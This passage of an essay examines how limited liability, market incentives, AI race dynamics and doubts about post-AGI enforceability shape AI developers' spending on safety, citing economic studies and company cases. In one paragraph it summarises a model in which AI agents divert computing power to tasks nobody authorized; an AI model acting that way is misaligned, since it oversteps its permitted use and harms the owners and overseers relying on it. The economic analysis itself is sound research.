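Later research makes the pattern more believable. A study by Lee and Bansal of 7,400 businesses belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups suggests that the groups place their most polluting activities in subsidiaries, according to the Strategic Management Society. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of oil wells as they changed hands. Low-earning wells are the most likely to be sold, and they tend to go to low-earning companies. After the sale they produce about as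 much as similar unsold wells, but their new operators are less likely to plug them. In a typical year, 8% of wells change operators, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*.

Old wells might go to small operators partly because small operators can run them more cheaply, but that alone would not obviously explain why the new operators plug them less often. The findings also make the results from Texas less encouraging. A bond requirement can push small operators out, but if the bonds are too small, large companies can still sell their worst wells to the small operators that remain.

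### Bankers with their own money at risk

Banks, like AI developers but unlike drillers, can take large risks for years without visible harm and then lose everything in a crisis.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied bank managers in New England between 1867 and 1880. Under the old law, a husband's creditors could usually take the property his wife had brought to the marriage. States then passed laws that protected wives' property, but only in new marriages. A manager who married after the change therefore had less household wealth at risk if his bank failed than one who had married before.

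Banks whose managers married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were greatest for managers whose liability had fallen the most. Men who married later may also have been younger and bolder, but age alone would not explain that pattern. Most of the harm fell on depositors and investors, who could have taken their money elsewhere, rather than on people who had no dealings with the banks.

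Before the 1930s, many American states made the shareholders of a failed bank pay an additional sum, often equal to the original face value of their shares. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter, Korteweg and Koudijs, 2019) compared about 4,200 banks in neighboring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had ordinary limited liability got into distress 29% more often than those whose shareholders owed the extra payment. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) found that the extra liability was associated with safer banking in normal times but not during widespread financial distress. The two results conflict for periods of widespread distress, which matter most for catastrophes, but the 2019 study makes the closer comparison, between similar banks on either side of a state border.

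### Weak firms that played safe

Some firms have become more cautious when facing possible ruin. Akey and Appel acknowledge several studies that contradict the idea that owners near bankruptcy take more risks with other people's money. One of them, *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje 2016), found that oil and gas companies made less risky investments as they approached financial distress. The shift was greatest at companies with bank loans or debts due soon. That suggests lenders were restraining them, but strangers who would be harmed in an accident have no similar control.

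*Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2011) examines liability more directly, by studying companies that learned that a chemical their workers had been exposed to could cause cancer, and that could therefore expect expensive lawsuits. These companies, especially the financially weak ones, tended to buy large businesses with steady income in unrelated industries, rather than pay out their remaining money to their owners or bet it on something risky. Managers have their own reason to keep a company alive, since they would lose their jobs if it failed. The purchases may have left more money for victims, but they did not make the chemicals safer.

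These results count against the prediction that limited liability leads to gambling. They are weaker evidence against the prediction that it reduces care, because a company can avoid risky investments and still spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders.

### The case of Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets users talk to AI-generated characters, went bankrupt in 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of minors. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024 Google hired its two founders and paid to license its technology. The Wall Street Journal reported the price as $2.7 billion, and much of that went to buying out the company's shareholders.

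Two months later Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of the company's chatbots. She argued that Google had contributed to the technology. Google said it had no part in designing or running the app. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including those against Google. Other families have brought similar cases.

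Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The filings did not disclose the terms, including how much each company agreed to pay.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Futurism, 2026). The bankruptcy followed the lawsuits, but they may not have caused it. In December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). That is about 3% of the company's 2023 valuation. The buyer in such a sale usually takes the business free of old claims, so anyone the company still owed would have to seek payment from the proceeds and the company's other remaining assets,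 after any lenders with a mortgage or similar security had been paid.

We cannot tell from a single company whether limited losses led to less care. Character.AI became stricter after the lawsuits began, and in November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations, but by then regulators and the public were also putting pressure on it. The case does show how quickly the money available to victims can shrink. The shareholders bought out in the 2024 deal had collected their gains before Garcia sued, so a judgment against the company would not have reduced those gains. Because Google was involved, the families had a defendant that could certainly pay.

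### From drillers to AI developers

In the best studies, owners spent less on prevention or took more risk when they had less to lose, and damage fell when Texas gave them more to lose. The direction of the effect is consistent across these studies, but its size for a leading AI developer is much harder to estimate.

The evidence can still be relevant to large companies. Many of the parent companies in the *Bestfoods* study were large, and the estimated increase in pollution was greater for plants with publicly traded parents, at about 17%. That figure depends on the same disputed use of logarithms. A rich company can have limited losses if its dangerous activities are carried out by a subsidiary that could not pay for the harm. AI developers could use the same arrangement, or leave risky uses of their models to small customers.

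But a driller with revenue of $86,000 has almost nothing to lose, while the owners of a leading AI developer could lose hundreds of billions of dollars. Shavell's model predicts that such owners will take a good deal of care, even if they would take more under full liability. None of the experiments included owners with nearly that much at stake, so they cannot show how much more care full liability would lead such owners to take.

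Firms that can pay for the harm they cause do not always take care, either. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2017) examined the chemical company DuPont, which released a toxic chemical from a West Virginia plant for decades. They concluded that this was a sensible risk for shareholders because DuPont had a fair chance of never having to pay for the harm.

The other large difference is that AI catastrophes have no past record from which to estimate the risk. Texas insurers could look up a driller's record, and the state could count its abandoned wells. AI developers' owners will respond to whatever probability they believe, and Trout expects overconfidence to be common in an industry with so many young companies backed by venture capital. Underestimating the risk could reduce safety spending more than a limit on losses would. In the earlier example of the $800 billion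 developer, halving the owners' stake cut safety spending by a third. If they kept the whole stake but believed the starting risk was 0.1% instead of 1%, they would spend nothing.

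## Do AI developers already have enough to lose?

AI developers already have reasons to spend a good deal on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI are each worth over a trillion dollars, their customers want safe products, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill their leaders too. But they are not reason enough when the harm to outsiders would reach many trillions of dollars, and competition can make some of these reasons ineffective.

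### What the owners could lose

Anthropic's shares closed at a record $121.04 on December 3, 2026, according to *Anthropic上演大反转* (快科技, a Chinese technology site, 2026). That morning, when the price was slightly lower, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (每日经济新闻, a Chinese newspaper, 2026) valued the company at $1.57 trillion. Valuations differ because news outlets count different numbers of shares. After the first day of trading, when the price was $97, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) valued the company at $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) valued it at $1.3 trillion. At the December 3 closing price, the higher share count would make the company worth about $2.2 trillion. OpenAI raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion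 valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026).

At $1.6 trillion, Anthropic is worth twice as much as the developer in the running example, so by the same formula its owners would accept half as much remaining risk. The table compares that level of risk with the level that would be best for everyone, for catastrophes of different sizes. It assumes that in a catastrophe the owners lose the full value of their shares but nothing else. It values each death at $10 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) explains that US agencies use this figure when they set safety rules.

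| Harm to outsiders | Cost | Remaining risk, compared with the best level |
|---|---|---|
| Damage like Hurricane Katrina's | $125 billion | 1.1 times as high |
| The $5 trillion cyberattack in the running example | $5 trillion | 4 times |
| 1.3 million deaths, the US toll from Covid-19 | $13 trillion | 9 times |
| Death of 1% of the world's people | $820 trillion | 510 times |
| Death of everyone | $82,000 trillion | 51,000 times |

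The objection is right for a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, because the owners' stake is so large that they would take almost the best level of care even if nobody could sue them. But that stake is much too small once deaths reach the millions. Economists usually put a lower value on lives in poorer countries, but even at $1 million per life, the death of everyone would cost about 5,000 times what Anthropic is worth.

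The value of the owners' stake also fluctuates. 快科技 reports that the shares fell to $73.85 on November 25, valuing the company at less than $1 trillion. If the owners had adjusted their safety spending to that price, the remaining risk would have been 64% higher than at the December price. Companies don't reset their safety budgets every week, and analysts attributed part of the swing to how few of the shares trade freely. But a lasting fall would weaken the owners' motive to spend on safety just when the company found it harder to raise money.

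### What customers will pay for

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for. Each business then negotiates a fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and competes for consumers. The AI lowers the businesses' production costs, but its mistakes cost them money, as when a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking.

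Competition pushes the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize the whole industry's profits. A business with a safer model has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals, but the industry doesn't gain when sales move from one business to another. Fiercer competition can also reduce spending on safety, because it leaves businesses with smaller profits to protect.

The provider may spend too little on safety training, because the training benefits every customer but the provider collects only part of that benefit in fees. Suppose $100 million of training would save customers $150 million. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the provider charges by subscription, it can raise its fees by only $75 million, so it won't pay for the training. It would pay if the training saved customers $300 million. The provider's incentive is weaker still if it charges by the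 amount of text processed, because higher fees then discourage customers from using the model.

These savings go to the customers themselves. If a criminal used the same model to design a virus, the travel agency would lose nothing, so it would not pay a higher fee to prevent that. The training customers pay for may still benefit other people, since a model trained to refuse one kind of harmful request may refuse others. But a travel agency has little reason to pay for testing whether the model could help someone make a weapon, or for protecting the model's weights from spies.

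Governments could make customers care more about safety by fining them for harm to outsiders. In the model, higher fines increase spending on safety, but they also reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. But a small business would be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay a fine on the scale of a catastrophe, so the threat of one would give it little extra reason to demand a safer AI model.

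### Shareholders with other investments

Many shareholders in an AI developer also own shares in other companies, which a catastrophe would damage too. Suppose a fund owns 1% each of Anthropic, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its Anthropic shares are worth $16 billion, and its shares in the other three are worth $125 billion at the November values that ABC News gives. If a catastrophe destroyed Anthropic and cut the other three companies' value by a fifth, the fund would lose $41 billion, about two and a half times the value of its Anthropic shares. But the fund could do little to prevent this, because Anthropic's founders control most of the votes.

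Small investors also have little reason to consider their own effect on the danger. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert some computing power from their owners' work to tasks nobody authorized. The more they divert, the more likely it is that a loss will hit every business. Investors account for that loss when they value AI capacity, but each treats its probability as fixed because one investor's purchases hardly change it, so together they may buy too much capacity.

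In Pinter's example with two industries, the opposite happens in one of them. Expanding AI there raises prices in the other industry, which leads that industry's AI agents to do more useful work. Pinter's reasoning fits the thousands of businesses that use AI better than a leading developer, whose decisions could noticeably change the risk.

### The decision-makers' own lives

The people who run a developer cannot diversify away the risk of their own deaths. At $10 million each, the lives of a dozen executives and directors are worth $120 million, less than a hundredth of 1% of Anthropic's value. But rich people would pay more than $10 million each to survive. Jones notes that $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. At that ratio, the life of a founder who spends $100 million a year is worth $18 billion.

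This figure understates the founder's motive, because the company pays for safety. A founder who owns 1% of a $1.6 trillion company bears one cent of each dollar it spends, but would lose $16 billion of shares and a life worth $18 billion if everyone died. The founder would therefore want the company to spend as if it had $3.4 trillion at stake, which would cut the remaining risk by slightly more than half. The loss to everyone would still be 24,000 times that amount.

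Fear of death also matters only in catastrophes that would probably kill the founder. A cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage would probably not kill the founder. A pandemic that killed one person in a hundred at random would add $180 million to the founder's average loss, about 1% of the value of the shares.

Concern for other people could have a much greater effect. A founder who would give up $1,000 to save any one stranger, and who cared equally about each of 8.2 billion people, would count human extinction as a loss of $8.2 trillion. That is over 200 times the value of the founder's own shares and life. Most people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, but even a small fraction of the $8.2 trillion could influence a founder more than money or survival.

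Jones offers a benchmark for what society should spend. If an average American's life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to that person, which is more than US GDP per person. Avoiding that risk for all 340 million Americans is worth $34 trillion. Anthropic's owners would pay at most $16 billion to avoid a 1% risk of losing the whole company.

Society should spend that much only if the money would remove the risk. Jones concludes that in most of his scenarios, the United States should spend at least 1% of its output a year, about $290 billion. The average across his simulations is over 8%. For both figures, he considers only people alive today. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

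Jones's central estimate, 15.8% of output a year, looks too high given its own assumption of a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, of which spending can remove at most half. Removing that half is worth $50,000 per person, but spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. Spending 1% of output, or $290 billion a year, is easier to defend. It would cost $8,500 per person over the decade, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.085 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would, but the owners of AI developers would not spend anything close to that amount to protect their own wealth.

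### Racing toward a loss

A large stake makes owners careful only if their care protects it. In a race, a rival might cause the catastrophe anyway.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which delays AGI but makes it less likely to cause a disaster. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and a disaster becomes more likely.

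When more than a certain number of firms are in the race, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, yet they keep racing. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

This also changes the effect of giving each firm more resources. More resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but they may raise or lower the danger, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical point. With few competitors, richer firms may be safer because they can spend more on both speed and safety. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the danger in a market with few developers.

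If a firm could convince its rivals that it would go slowly, they would slow down too, and all of them might be better off. A delay like Anthropic's in November would have this effect only if its rivals expected the caution to last. Rules that apply to every firm solve that problem, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation while continuing to race.

### When a shared catastrophe cancels out

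Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how the fear of catastrophe can drop out of the decision altogether. Two players, such as two countries or two developers, can each deploy AGI. Deployment costs I and has a probability π of being safe. If it is safe, the players share a prize worth V, with a fraction s going to whoever comes second. If it isn't, each of them loses D. A player who deploys first can expect

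(1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and one who lets the other go first can expect

sπV − (1 − π)D

Both expressions contain the same average loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it makes no difference to which is larger. Going first is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2s)π)

and D does not appear in this condition.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, has a 90% chance of being safe, and gives the loser nothing. The table shows how large the prize must be before a player deploys, depending on what the player takes into account.

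| When the player deploys | If a catastrophe costs each player $10 trillion | If it costs each player $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| When going first is better than letting the rival do so | $0.11 trillion | $0.11 trillion |
| When the player expects to gain overall | $1.2 trillion | $11.2 trillion |
| When the two players together expect to gain | $2.3 trillion | $22.3 trillion |

If the prize is $1 trillion and a catastrophe would cost each player $10 trillion, a player loses $200 billion on average by deploying and $1 trillion by letting the rival deploy. So each player deploys, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region." A worse catastrophe makes the region larger, because it raises the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile without making either player more reluctant to go first.

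In the earlier race example, the existing business made the developer more cautious because the developer's own haste put the business in danger. In Tan's model, the rival's haste endangers the business just as much.

A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it estimates a 90% chance of deploying safely itself and an 85% chance for its rival, going first lowers the risk by five percentage points, which is worth $500 billion to it when D is $10 trillion. Its leaders will therefore race harder if they fear a catastrophe more. Tan cites statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning. It may be sound for one of them, but not for all three, because only one developer can be safer than both of the others.

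Tan considers two remedies. One is an extra liability that falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe system, so it does not cancel out. To make that player as cautious as the two players' combined interests require, the liability must equal 2D, or $20 trillion when D is $10 trillion. Under the usual rule, the liability would be only D, to cover the rival's loss, but in the race the player also ignores its own loss. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up $20 trillion, but a smaller liability would still help. A liability of $1 trillion would double the prize needed to trigger deployment, from $0.11 trillion to $0.22 trillion.

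In Tan's version, the player deposits the money beforehand and loses it if they deploy the system without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. But in the formula, the player loses the money only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If a player who skipped certification were sure to lose the deposit, the example would require only $2 trillion, which is still more than Anthropic is worth.

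The other remedy is to share the prize with the loser. The share that restores caution is

s = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example, this share is 48% of the prize, and it approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse. If the players shared the prize equally, neither would gain anything by going first. Tan suggests using a windfall clause to share the prize, but its effect depends on who receives the money. If the winner paid the public instead of its rival, it would have to give away 95% of the prize to have the same effect. Paying the rival works about twice as well because it makes winning less valuable and losing less bad.

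### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Tan assumes two players, while AI has several leading developers. Tan argues that extra players do not change the main result, since a player comparing leading with following still counts the same loss in both cases. But extra players do make the remedies harder. With five developers that would each lose $10 trillion, the liability would have to be $50 trillion. Under prize sharing, each of the four losers would need about 20% of the prize, which would leave the winner only slightly more. Both calculations count only the players' losses. Two large countries might suffer much of the harm themselves, but most of the people a company's AI could hurt would be outsiders, so the company's liability would have to be even larger.

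A more important assumption is that if one player waits, the other will certainly deploy. Suppose instead that the rival might also wait, in which case nobody deploys. With a $1 trillion prize and a $10 trillion loss, a developer now waits if it thinks its rival is less than 20% likely to deploy. If the loss is $100 trillion, it waits unless that chance is above 92%. The size of the catastrophe matters again, and the owners' stake can make them careful. More competitors weaken the effect. If each of five rivals independently had a 40% chance of deploying, the chance that at least one would deploy would be 92%.

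Reliable information about rivals could therefore lead developers to act more safely. Tan suggests monitoring computing power and requiring independent audits, so that a developer far ahead would know it had time for more testing. But the same information could lead a developer to rush to finish if it showed that a rival was nearly ready.

Tan's race also ends with the first deployment, but real developers release competing models one after another, and each may add its own danger. If two systems each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 19% chance that at least one did. Deploying the second system would therefore add nine percentage points of risk, which would cost its developer $900 billion on average when D is $10 trillion, and that cost would not cancel out.

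The winner also doesn't take everything today. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic led in sales to businesses and OpenAI in sales to consumers. If AGI profits were divided in the same proportion as this revenue, the loser would get 37%, and a player in the example would deploy only for a prize above $0.43 trillion. That threshold is about four times as high as in a winner-take-all race, but still far below the $2.3 trillion above which the players together would gain.

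Today's revenue may be a poor guide to a race for AGI, because Tan expects whichever developer gets there first to outpace its rivals in every field. A developer would have a strong reason to hurry if it expected losing to make its shares worthless, but could take its time if it expected second place to be worth a trillion dollars.

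## What if contracts and shares stop being enforceable after radical change?

Second place in an AGI race might be worth a trillion dollars, but only if shares are still enforceable when the race is over. A transformative outcome could weaken both shareholders' claims on a company's profits and victims' claims on its assets for damages. Owners who doubt that their shares will be honored have less to protect, and they have less to fear from causing harm if they doubt that victims could collect.

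### Four ways a claim can fail

| What goes wrong | Owners' gains | Owners' losses |
|---|---|---|
| No court can enforce claims | Cut off, except for whoever holds the assets in fact | Liability cut off |
| The state taxes or seizes the company | Reduced or cut off | Not cut off |
| The developer is too powerful for anyone to compel | Cut off for outside investors, but not for the people in control | Liability cut off |
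| Money buys little that matters | Still paid, but worth less to the owners | Damages and fines hurt less; injury and death hurt as much as before |

Three of the four weaken the threat of damages as well as the promise of profit. The people who run a developer may also fare much better in a breakdown than its other shareholders. If courts stopped working, outside investors could not make the company pay a dividend, but whoever held its computers and models could keep using them.

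### OpenAI's warning about money

OpenAI once warned its investors about the last case in the table. It said they might find it hard to predict "what role money will play in a post-AGI world," as NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reported. It also said they could lose their whole investment and advised them to think of it as a kind of donation.

Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the sentence doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders expected money to lose its importance. OpenAI's current description of itself, *Our structure*, no longer includes the warning. Since the reorganization of October 2025, all the company's owners have held ordinary stock.

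The columnist Matt Levine imagined how the warning might come true in a 2023 passage quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). In his scenario, OpenAI pays its investors everything it owes them, and its AI then makes the world so rich that nobody needs Microsoft's products. The investors have no legal complaint, but their money no longer buys them much that other people lack. An investor who expected this would care mostly about profits that arrive before AGI and about surviving to enjoy the abundance.

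### Contracts that ended at AGI

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, agreed to lose some of its contractual rights when OpenAI achieved AGI. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. According to a news report that Willison cites, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

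The October 2025 agreement, which Microsoft (2025) summarized, made three changes:

- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would cover models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.
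- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, but could spread the payments over a longer time.

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, at the same percentage but with a limit on the total. Microsoft kept its license through 2032 but lost exclusivity. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. This is clearly true for the payments, but the announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research methods, so the clause may still apply to those.

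The old terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to reach AGI quickly. Suppose it owed Microsoft $10 billion a year until the panel verified AGI. Verification would then be worth $10 billion a year to OpenAI's other owners, on top of anything AGI itself earned. In the earlier race example, a larger prize made immediate release more attractive when the existing business stayed the same. Payments that stop on a fixed date do not have that effect.

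### A developer too powerful to sue

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) recognized that a company might become too powerful to be held to the clause they proposed. They define windfall profits as extremely high annual profits, with a rough threshold of 1% of the world's output. They point out that any company that owed money under the clause would be among the world's most powerful actors. It might win every lawsuit, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers.

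They suggest several safeguards. The contract could name courts that work well and have wide reach. The company could agree to pay the legal fees of the distributor, the body that receives the money and passes it on. The distributor could also own part of the company, or have access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court.

Most of these would help against a stubborn company in a working legal system. Legal fees and a good choice of court are useful only while judges can enforce their orders. The ownership stake would not let the distributor replace directors who refused to pay, because O'Keefe and colleagues say elsewhere that the shares should carry no votes. Access to the company's AI comes closest to addressing the imbalance of power, but the company would have to keep that promise after it had become powerful. To avoid relying on the promise, the distributor would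 need its own copy of the system beforehand, which would create security risks. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

Enforcement can weaken long before a company earns 1% of the world's output. When OpenAI was planning its reorganization, the law professor Jill Horwitz was not sure that California's attorney general would sue to protect the nonprofit that controlled it. With $150 billion at stake, she said in Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, "the law has a way of getting weak." The attorneys general of California and Delaware did get involved, and OpenAI says it talked with them for nearly a year before it completed the change.

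### A government that takes control

O'Keefe and colleagues expect that mass unemployment and a great concentration of wealth would create strong political pressure to tax or seize AI companies' gains. The US Constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation." Full payment would leave the owners about as rich as before, but a low payment would reduce their private stake.

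*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) explains how the government might take control of Anthropic without paying for the whole company. If a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each, taking all of them costs $200 million, but taking 51% costs $102 million and still gives control. Anthropic might cost even less relative to its value, because the shares that control it carry no claim on its profits. A court would probably put some value on control, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic then hoped to sell shares.

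The other shareholders would keep their shares in a company that the government ran. Porcaro thinks they might have a surprisingly weak case for compensation, because Anthropic's legal form allows its directors to put its public purpose ahead of profit. But nobody has tested this approach in court. Shareholders would sue, engineers might leave, and judges might find that the president needed approval from Congress.

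A small chance of seizure makes little difference to safety spending. If the owners of the $800 billion developer in the running example saw a 10% chance of keeping only a quarter of its value, the expected value of their stake would fall to $740 billion. They would then spend $2.0 billion on safety instead of $2.1 billion.

How the prospect of seizure affects developers' caution depends largely on the reason for the seizure. Porcaro imagines the government stepping in because a company is close to developing a dangerous technology, because its laboratory has produced a bioweapon, or because a war has broken out. Owners who expect to lose the company if it succeeds have less to protect, while those who expect to lose it after a dangerous mistake have another reason to avoid mistakes. A government could therefore make developers more careful by stating clearly which conduct would lead it to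 intervene, whereas unpredictable intervention would mostly make their shares worth less.

The state can also reduce a company's value without taking it over. In June 2026, after the US government restricted exports of an Anthropic model, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the government's power to shut the company down as a problem for investors. Courts provide some protection, but not reliably. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, and a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September.

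### Adding doubt to the formula

The formula for safety spending can include these doubts if each claim is multiplied by the probability that it holds. Let q be the probability that the owners can still collect their gains if no catastrophe happens, and r the probability that victims can collect damages if one does. The private stake is then

S = qV + rL

where V is what the shares would be worth if nobody doubted them, and L is what the law would make the owners pay. The table uses the running example, with V at $800 billion. To show the full effect of doubt about damages, it sets aside limited liability and makes the owners responsible for all $5 trillion of external harm.

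| Chance that owners can collect | Chance that victims can collect | Private stake | Safety spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $5.8 trillion | $4.1 billion | 0.017% |
| 50% | 100% | $5.4 trillion | $4.0 billion | 0.019% |
| 100% | 10% | $1.3 trillion | $2.6 billion | 0.077% |
| 100% | 0% | $800 billion | $2.1 billion | 0.125% |
| 50% | 0% | $400 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.25% |
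| 10% | 0% | $80 billion | Nothing | 1% |

Doubt about whether owners will keep their profits, like a limit on gains, hardly affects safety spending while the threat of damages is credible. Once that threat disappears, expected profits are the owners' only financial reason to spend on safety. If they then think they have less than a 12.5% chance of keeping those profits, they spend nothing on safety.

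Limited liability already removes most of L for shareholders, but they can still gain if victims cannot sue. The running example assumes that a catastrophe makes the company worthless. Suppose instead that the company would still be worth $300 billion after a catastrophe if nobody could sue it. The owners would lose only $500 billion, so they would spend $1.6 billion on safety and leave a 0.2% risk of catastrophe.

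The market price of a real company already reflects investors' doubts about whether their claims will hold. If buyers value Anthropic at $1.6 trillion and think their claims have an even chance of holding, they must believe the company would be worth $3.2 trillion without that doubt. Halving the market price to account for the doubt would count it twice.

Doubt about whether gains can be collected can also make a developer more patient. In the earlier race example, halving an $800 billion prize led a developer with a $60 billion existing business to test its model first. Doubt that halves the expected value of the prize has the same effect, provided the existing business pays its owners before the change. But a founder who controls a company and owns 1% of it can expect only 1% of its profits under present law. If control of the technology, rather than shares, determined who received the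 gains, winning could be worth far more to that founder, who would then have more reason to hurry.

### Why promises to pay later inherit the problem

Damages, windfall clauses and profit caps all depend on someone making a company pay after AI has made it rich or caused a disaster. If victims have a 10% chance of collecting, a law that makes owners liable for $5 trillion gives them an expected loss of only $500 billion. In theory a court could offset this by awarding $50 trillion, but no company could pay that.

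Tan's proposal that the winner of a race should share the prize with the loser has a similar limit. In the earlier example, restoring caution required giving the loser about 48% of the prize. If the loser has an even chance of receiving its share, the winner has to promise 95%. If the chance is below about 48%, even promising the whole prize does not restore caution.

Doubt about enforcement makes a windfall clause less of a burden on the company that signs it. Owners who are sure that nobody will enforce the clause expect to keep all their profits, so signing it does not weaken their reason to prevent a catastrophe, but it also brings no benefit to anyone else.

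The problem is worse when payment is due far in the future. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, will receive additional shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Those shares could be very valuable, but only if shares still carry their present rights in 2040. Collecting payments in advance avoids this problem because the developer pays while courts can still force it to.

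### Do investors doubt their claims?

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation, should rise if people expect transformative AI, whether they think it will go well or badly. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or dead by then, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money.

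In the original version of their argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They suggested that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive within that time or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

Doubt about whether claims will be honored should also raise interest rates. Someone who thought there was a good chance that nobody would repay a 30-year bond would demand a higher return or spend the money today. Low rates therefore suggest that most lenders do not expect contracts to become unenforceable. But lenders may not have considered the possibility, and those who expect no radical change have no reason to.

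In a newer model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, AI that can do most human work lowers interest rates. In the main version, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the rate on safe loans falls to almost zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. If the model is right, we can infer little from low rates about whether investors expect transformative AI.

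Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields, the returns that buyers of long-term bonds receive, typically fell when companies released new AI models and stayed lower for weeks. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reproduces this finding. In a simple standard model, the fall means that investors expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes, including extinction and the end of scarcity, were less likely. It would be odd for a more capable AI model to have that effect unless investors had expected an even better one. In Maresca's model, yields could instead have fallen because investors took transformative AI more seriously.

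None of these results isolates the effect of doubt about enforcement. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) even assumes that the wealth people hold when transformative AI arrives determines their share of income afterward, which is possible only if others still honor their claims.

The terms companies negotiate may be better evidence. In October 2025 Microsoft obtained rights to models that OpenAI might build after AGI. It would have had little reason to ask for them if it thought contracts would become worthless at that point. However, those rights end in 2032, and the negotiations are not evidence of whether victims of a catastrophe could collect compensation.

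### Claims that outlasted earlier upheavals

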